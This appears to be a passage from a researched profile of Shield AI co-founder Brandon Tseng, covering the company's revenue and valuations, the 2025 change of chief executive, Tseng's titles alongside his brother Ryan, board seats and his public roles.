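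The company may also be shortening its name to "Shield", though this looks more like a change of branding than a new legal name. It called itself Shield AI in October, but its announcement of the Echodyne deal, *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (Shield AI, 2026), begins with "Shield today announced". Singsit (2026) also used "Shield" in *Shield agrees $5.3bn acquisition of radar maker Echodyne*, while Fletcher (2026) used "Shield AI" in *Shield AI to acquire radar maker Echodyne to bust drones*, as did Newdick and Seck in December. Steele had already used "Shield" as a short form in May.

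### Revenue and staff

Revenue has grown more slowly than the valuation. Shield AI took in about $300 million in 2025, short of its $400 million target. Anduril had reported $1 billion for 2024. In March 2026, Brandon Tseng and the finance chief, Kingsley Afemikhe, projected that revenue would grow by more than 80%. Mathews (2026) calculated in *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue* that this would mean at least $540 million for 2026, excluding Aechelon.

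It isn't clear which twelve months these figures cover. Steele told employees in May that revenue had doubled in the 2026 financial year, and he placed the funding announcement of 26 March late in its fourth quarter, so that year probably ended in March. The $300 million may likewise belong to the year that ended in March 2025, since Mathews published the figure before the end of December 2025 and a shortfall in that financial year would fit better with an accident in 2024. If so, the company may already have passed $540 million by the spring of 2026.

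If the published years are correct, the $5.6 billion valuation was about 19 times Shield AI's 2025 revenue, and the $12.7 billion valuation of March 2026 was about 42 times. The March valuation was about 24 times the $540 million in revenue projected for 2026, and the November valuation was about 53 times. That last ratio is too high because the valuation probably includes Echodyne and Aechelon, while the revenue includes neither. Even so, investors are mostly paying for future sales. In 2025, Steele planned to reach $1 billion in annual revenue for 2028, and the X-BAT will contribute little to that if production only starts to grow in 2029.

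The workforce has also grown, from about 1,200 people in December 2025 to nearly 2,300 in November 2026. Some of the new employees presumably came with Aechelon.

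## Tseng's posts at the company and his position today

Brandon Tseng has held two main posts at Shield AI, first chief operating officer and then president, but he has never been chief executive. His brother Ryan held that job from the founding until May 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Shield AI hires former Splunk chief as CEO* (2025). Gary Steele succeeded Ryan and was still chief executive on 5 November 2026, when Fletcher reported Steele's reasons for buying Echodyne.

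### From chief operating officer to president

Tseng may have had no title beyond co-founder at first, since the company's 2017 press release gave him no other.

By 10 September 2020 he was chief operating officer, the executive who usually oversees a company's daily work. Shield AI (2020) used the title that day in a press release about an award. NDIA's biography for a March 2021 conference still listed him as chief operating officer, as does an undated speaker biography from Fast Company.

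Tseng was president by 6 December 2023, when he submitted his statement to the Senate forum as "President and Co-Founder". That leaves a gap of almost three years in which he could have changed jobs. The conference biography may also have been slightly out of date, as such biographies often are.

For part of his time as president, Tseng was also chief growth officer. An April 2024 archived copy of his company profile lists both titles, as does a February 2025 copy of Shield AI's leadership page, *Lead To Serve Others*. He may already have been chief growth officer when he wrote to the Senate, since people often shorten their titles.

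By May 2026, Shield AI's leadership page, now titled *Lead to serve others*, listed Tseng only as "President & Co-Founder", without his growth title. He probably gave up that title around the time Steele arrived, when the executives divided their work differently, but he kept much of the growth work.

The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times called Tseng co-founder and president on 13 September 2026. The word it used for president, *zongcai*, can be used loosely in Chinese, but Taiwanese newspapers normally use a different word for a chief executive. Tseng was still speaking for the company in December, when he told Newdick and Seck what he expected from the X-BAT's first flight.

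### What his job covers

According to the company's 2024 profile, Tseng led "all aspects of growth". It listed five areas:

- business development, which means finding customers and winning contracts
- corporate development, which mostly means buying other companies
- strategy
- marketing
- government relations, which means dealing with lawmakers and officials

These jobs overlap more at a defence company than at most other companies. Shield AI's customers are governments, so the officials who set military budgets and requirements also affect what it can sell. A company that wants to sell a new kind of aircraft may first have to persuade the military that it needs one.

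Tseng worked on acquisitions, including that of Sentient Vision Systems, an Australian company whose software searches wide areas for moving objects. In April 2024, he spoke to Fortune (2024) about the deal. Shield AI planned to fly V-BATs with Sentient's technology later that year.

Tseng also raises money, which the 2024 profile doesn't mention. Mathews reported that by December 2025 he was leading growth from Washington, D.C., and concentrating on customers and investors. He works close to Congress and the Pentagon but across the country from Shield AI's headquarters in San Diego.

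Other people now hold some of his earlier duties. Ryan oversees strategy and acquisitions, and Steele hired a chief marketing officer. Shield AI's 2026 leadership page also lists a chief revenue officer, Frank Dimina, and an executive vice president for international business development, Bob Harward. Their jobs could overlap with Tseng's work on sales. The page doesn't show who reports to whom, so one or both may work for him.

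An undated biography from EvoNexus, a start-up incubator, omits the title of chief growth officer but still lists all five areas as Tseng's. It otherwise repeats the older company profile almost word for word. Mathews's account is a better guide to his current job because it draws on interviews with all three men after the change.

### The 2025 change of chief executive

Shield AI (2025) announced on 12 March that Steele would replace Ryan on 13 May and join the board. Steele had founded the cybersecurity company Proofpoint and later ran Splunk, which makes data analysis software. Cisco bought Splunk for $28 billion in 2024 and kept Steele on to run its sales and marketing.

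Ryan said in the announcement that Shield AI needed someone who knew software well and had already greatly expanded a technology company. Demand for its autonomy software was growing, and so was its aircraft business. He told Mathews that when the company reached 1,000 employees, he had doubted whether he was the person to take it to 5,000. He also said he had never felt particularly attached to being chief executive.

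Peter Levine, the Andreessen Horowitz investor on the board, gave a similar reason. The board wanted more emphasis on software because the company planned to sell Hivemind to many organisations that build their own hardware. Steele had spent his career selling software to large organisations, though he came from outside the defence industry.

Ryan and Levine both said the change was Ryan's idea. Ryan raised it with the board in the winter of 2024–25, when the directors encouraged him to stay, and again after the company's funding round closed. Levine said Ryan "wasn't pushed out", and Ryan denied that the change was connected to the 2024 accident.

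Shield AI announced the funding round only about a week before it announced Steele's appointment, which is a little odd because finding a chief executive normally takes months. Either the round had closed well before the company made it public, or the board was already talking to Steele. Neither would contradict Ryan's claim that he started the process.

It's harder to judge whether the directors were pleased to see Ryan step down. The accident had hurt sales while he was in charge, and he and Levine both have reasons to describe the handover kindly. Still, Ryan kept a senior job and a seat on the board, which would be unusual if the directors had lost confidence in him.

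It is unclear whether the board considered Brandon. He had come to Shield AI from the Navy and had never run a large software business, so he wouldn't have been an obvious choice given the reasons Ryan and Levine gave.

Ryan's new job changed during the first few months. In March 2025 the plan was for him to work with senior defence officials, foreign governments and other aerospace companies, and CSIS described much the same job in June. That role was close to Brandon's work on government relations, so the brothers could easily have ended up talking to the same people. By December Ryan was chief strategy officer and oversaw acquisitions, while Brandon dealt with customers and investors.

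Steele runs the business and does much of the senior hiring, and had brought in four executives by December 2025. He and the brothers told Mathews that they talked every day and had found a balance. Levine called it the best handover from a founder to a new chief executive that he had seen, but he had helped choose Steele and was speaking only seven months afterward.

### Two presidents

Shield AI's May 2026 leadership page lists both Brandon Tseng and his brother Ryan as president and co-founder, and Ryan also as chief strategy officer.

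Brandon was already president when his brother Ryan stepped down as chief executive and received the same title. Brandon kept his. The March 2025 announcement of Ryan's new title didn't mention that Brandon already held it, so a reader could reasonably have thought that Ryan was replacing him.

Later articles usually mention only the brother they are about. CSIS introduced Ryan as president in June 2025, as did Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* in June 2026. Mathews called Brandon president in March 2026. All three descriptions are correct, but none means that the other brother had left the post.

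The Key Executives, a small business website, lists Ryan as "President of Strategic Growth Initiatives". The company's leadership page doesn't use that title, so it is probably an old one or The Key Executives' own version.

Sharing the title is unusual, but Shield AI is a Delaware company, and Delaware law lets a company choose its officers' titles and duties. A president often ranks just below the chief executive and runs daily operations. At Shield AI, Steele does more of that work, and the brothers' jobs are closer to those of a head of growth and a head of strategy.

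Brandon Tseng explained the purchase of Aechelon to Mathews in March 2026, but said that Aechelon's chief executive, Nacho Sanz-Pastor, would report to Steele.

### Shares, board seats and votes

The company told Mathews that the brothers are still "significant shareholders" but wouldn't say how much voting power they have. Shield AI is private, so it doesn't have to publish regular ownership reports as publicly traded companies do.

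The brothers' percentage stake has almost certainly fallen as the company has issued new shares. In the March 2026 round, for example, new shares made up about 12% of the company, so somebody who owned 10% beforehand and bought nothing would have owned about 8.8% afterwards. The brothers' actual holdings could be larger or smaller.

The evidence for their board seats is better. When an American company sells shares privately, it usually files a notice called a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The notice lists the company's directors and executive officers but not their shareholdings.

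Both brothers were directors in January 2024, according to Ithildin's online dossier on Shield AI, which cites a notice from that month. Innolope's *Shield AI Inc* summarises a later notice, which lists twelve directors, including Steele and both brothers, and still describes Brandon as an executive officer.

Innolope's summary gives no date for the notice, but it probably dates from between Steele's arrival and the March 2026 funding round. The list doesn't include David Mussafer, chairman of the investment firm Advent, who was due to join the board as part of that round. His arrival would have brought the board to thirteen if nobody left. Todd Combs of JPMorganChase was to become a board observer, a role that normally involves attending meetings without a vote.

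The brothers hold two of the twelve or thirteen board seats, so they couldn't win a board vote alone. The company told Mathews that no individual could change its leadership and that the whole board made such decisions. But shareholders normally choose the directors, and some founders have shares with extra votes or a right to fill certain seats. We can't say how much control the Tsengs would have in a serious dispute with Steele or the investors without knowing whether they have either.

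Founders who stay can cause trouble for a new chief executive. Mathews gave the example of Uber, where there were reports of power struggles after Travis Kalanick stepped down as chief executive but remained on the board. The founder of the dating company Bumble stepped back as chief executive and returned about a year later. Steele said he had founded a company himself and understood what the brothers' roles meant.

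The oldest Form D notice in *Shield AI Inc*, an index of these filings, is from 31 May 2016 and covers about $2.6 million in shares. Shield AI won its first Pentagon contract almost three months later, so at least some investors had backed it before the government did. The founders usually mention raising $800,000 that year, but that was probably only part of the total.

### Public roles and honours

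Tseng often speaks for Shield AI in public, especially about its funding and its military customers. In March 2026 he and the finance chief presented the company's new funding and revenue forecast to Mathews. Tseng said talks with investors had begun the previous November. Completing the funding depended on regulators approving the Aechelon purchase, and he said the company would "re-evaluate" the arrangement with investors if the purchase was blocked.

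He also answered questions in writing for the Liberty Times article of September 2026. Shield AI works with Taiwan's state weapons developer and with private companies there. Tseng told the newspaper that Hivemind had run on more than 40 kinds of platform. Steele had counted 30 classes of vehicle in May, though the two men may have counted slightly different things.

Tseng's 2023 statement to the Senate was for a forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, hosted with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The forum was one of a series of closed meetings where senators heard from company leaders, researchers and campaigners, so his statement was not sworn testimony at a public committee hearing.

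Tseng appears in *Unknown: Killer Robots*, a 2023 Netflix documentary about military uses of AI. He has also given long interviews on podcasts, including the Shawn Ryan Show and Masters of Scale.

Outside the company, he sits on the board of the C4 Foundation, a charity for SEAL families. It is named after Charles Keating IV, a SEAL who died in combat in Iraq in 2016.

In 2020, WIRED included Tseng and Ryan in WIRED25, its annual list of people it described as making things better, along with Apple's Tim Cook and SpaceX's Gwynne Shotwell. Shield AI's press release about this award is the one that called Brandon chief operating officer. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) lists him among its "Innovators" as co-founder and president of Shield AI.
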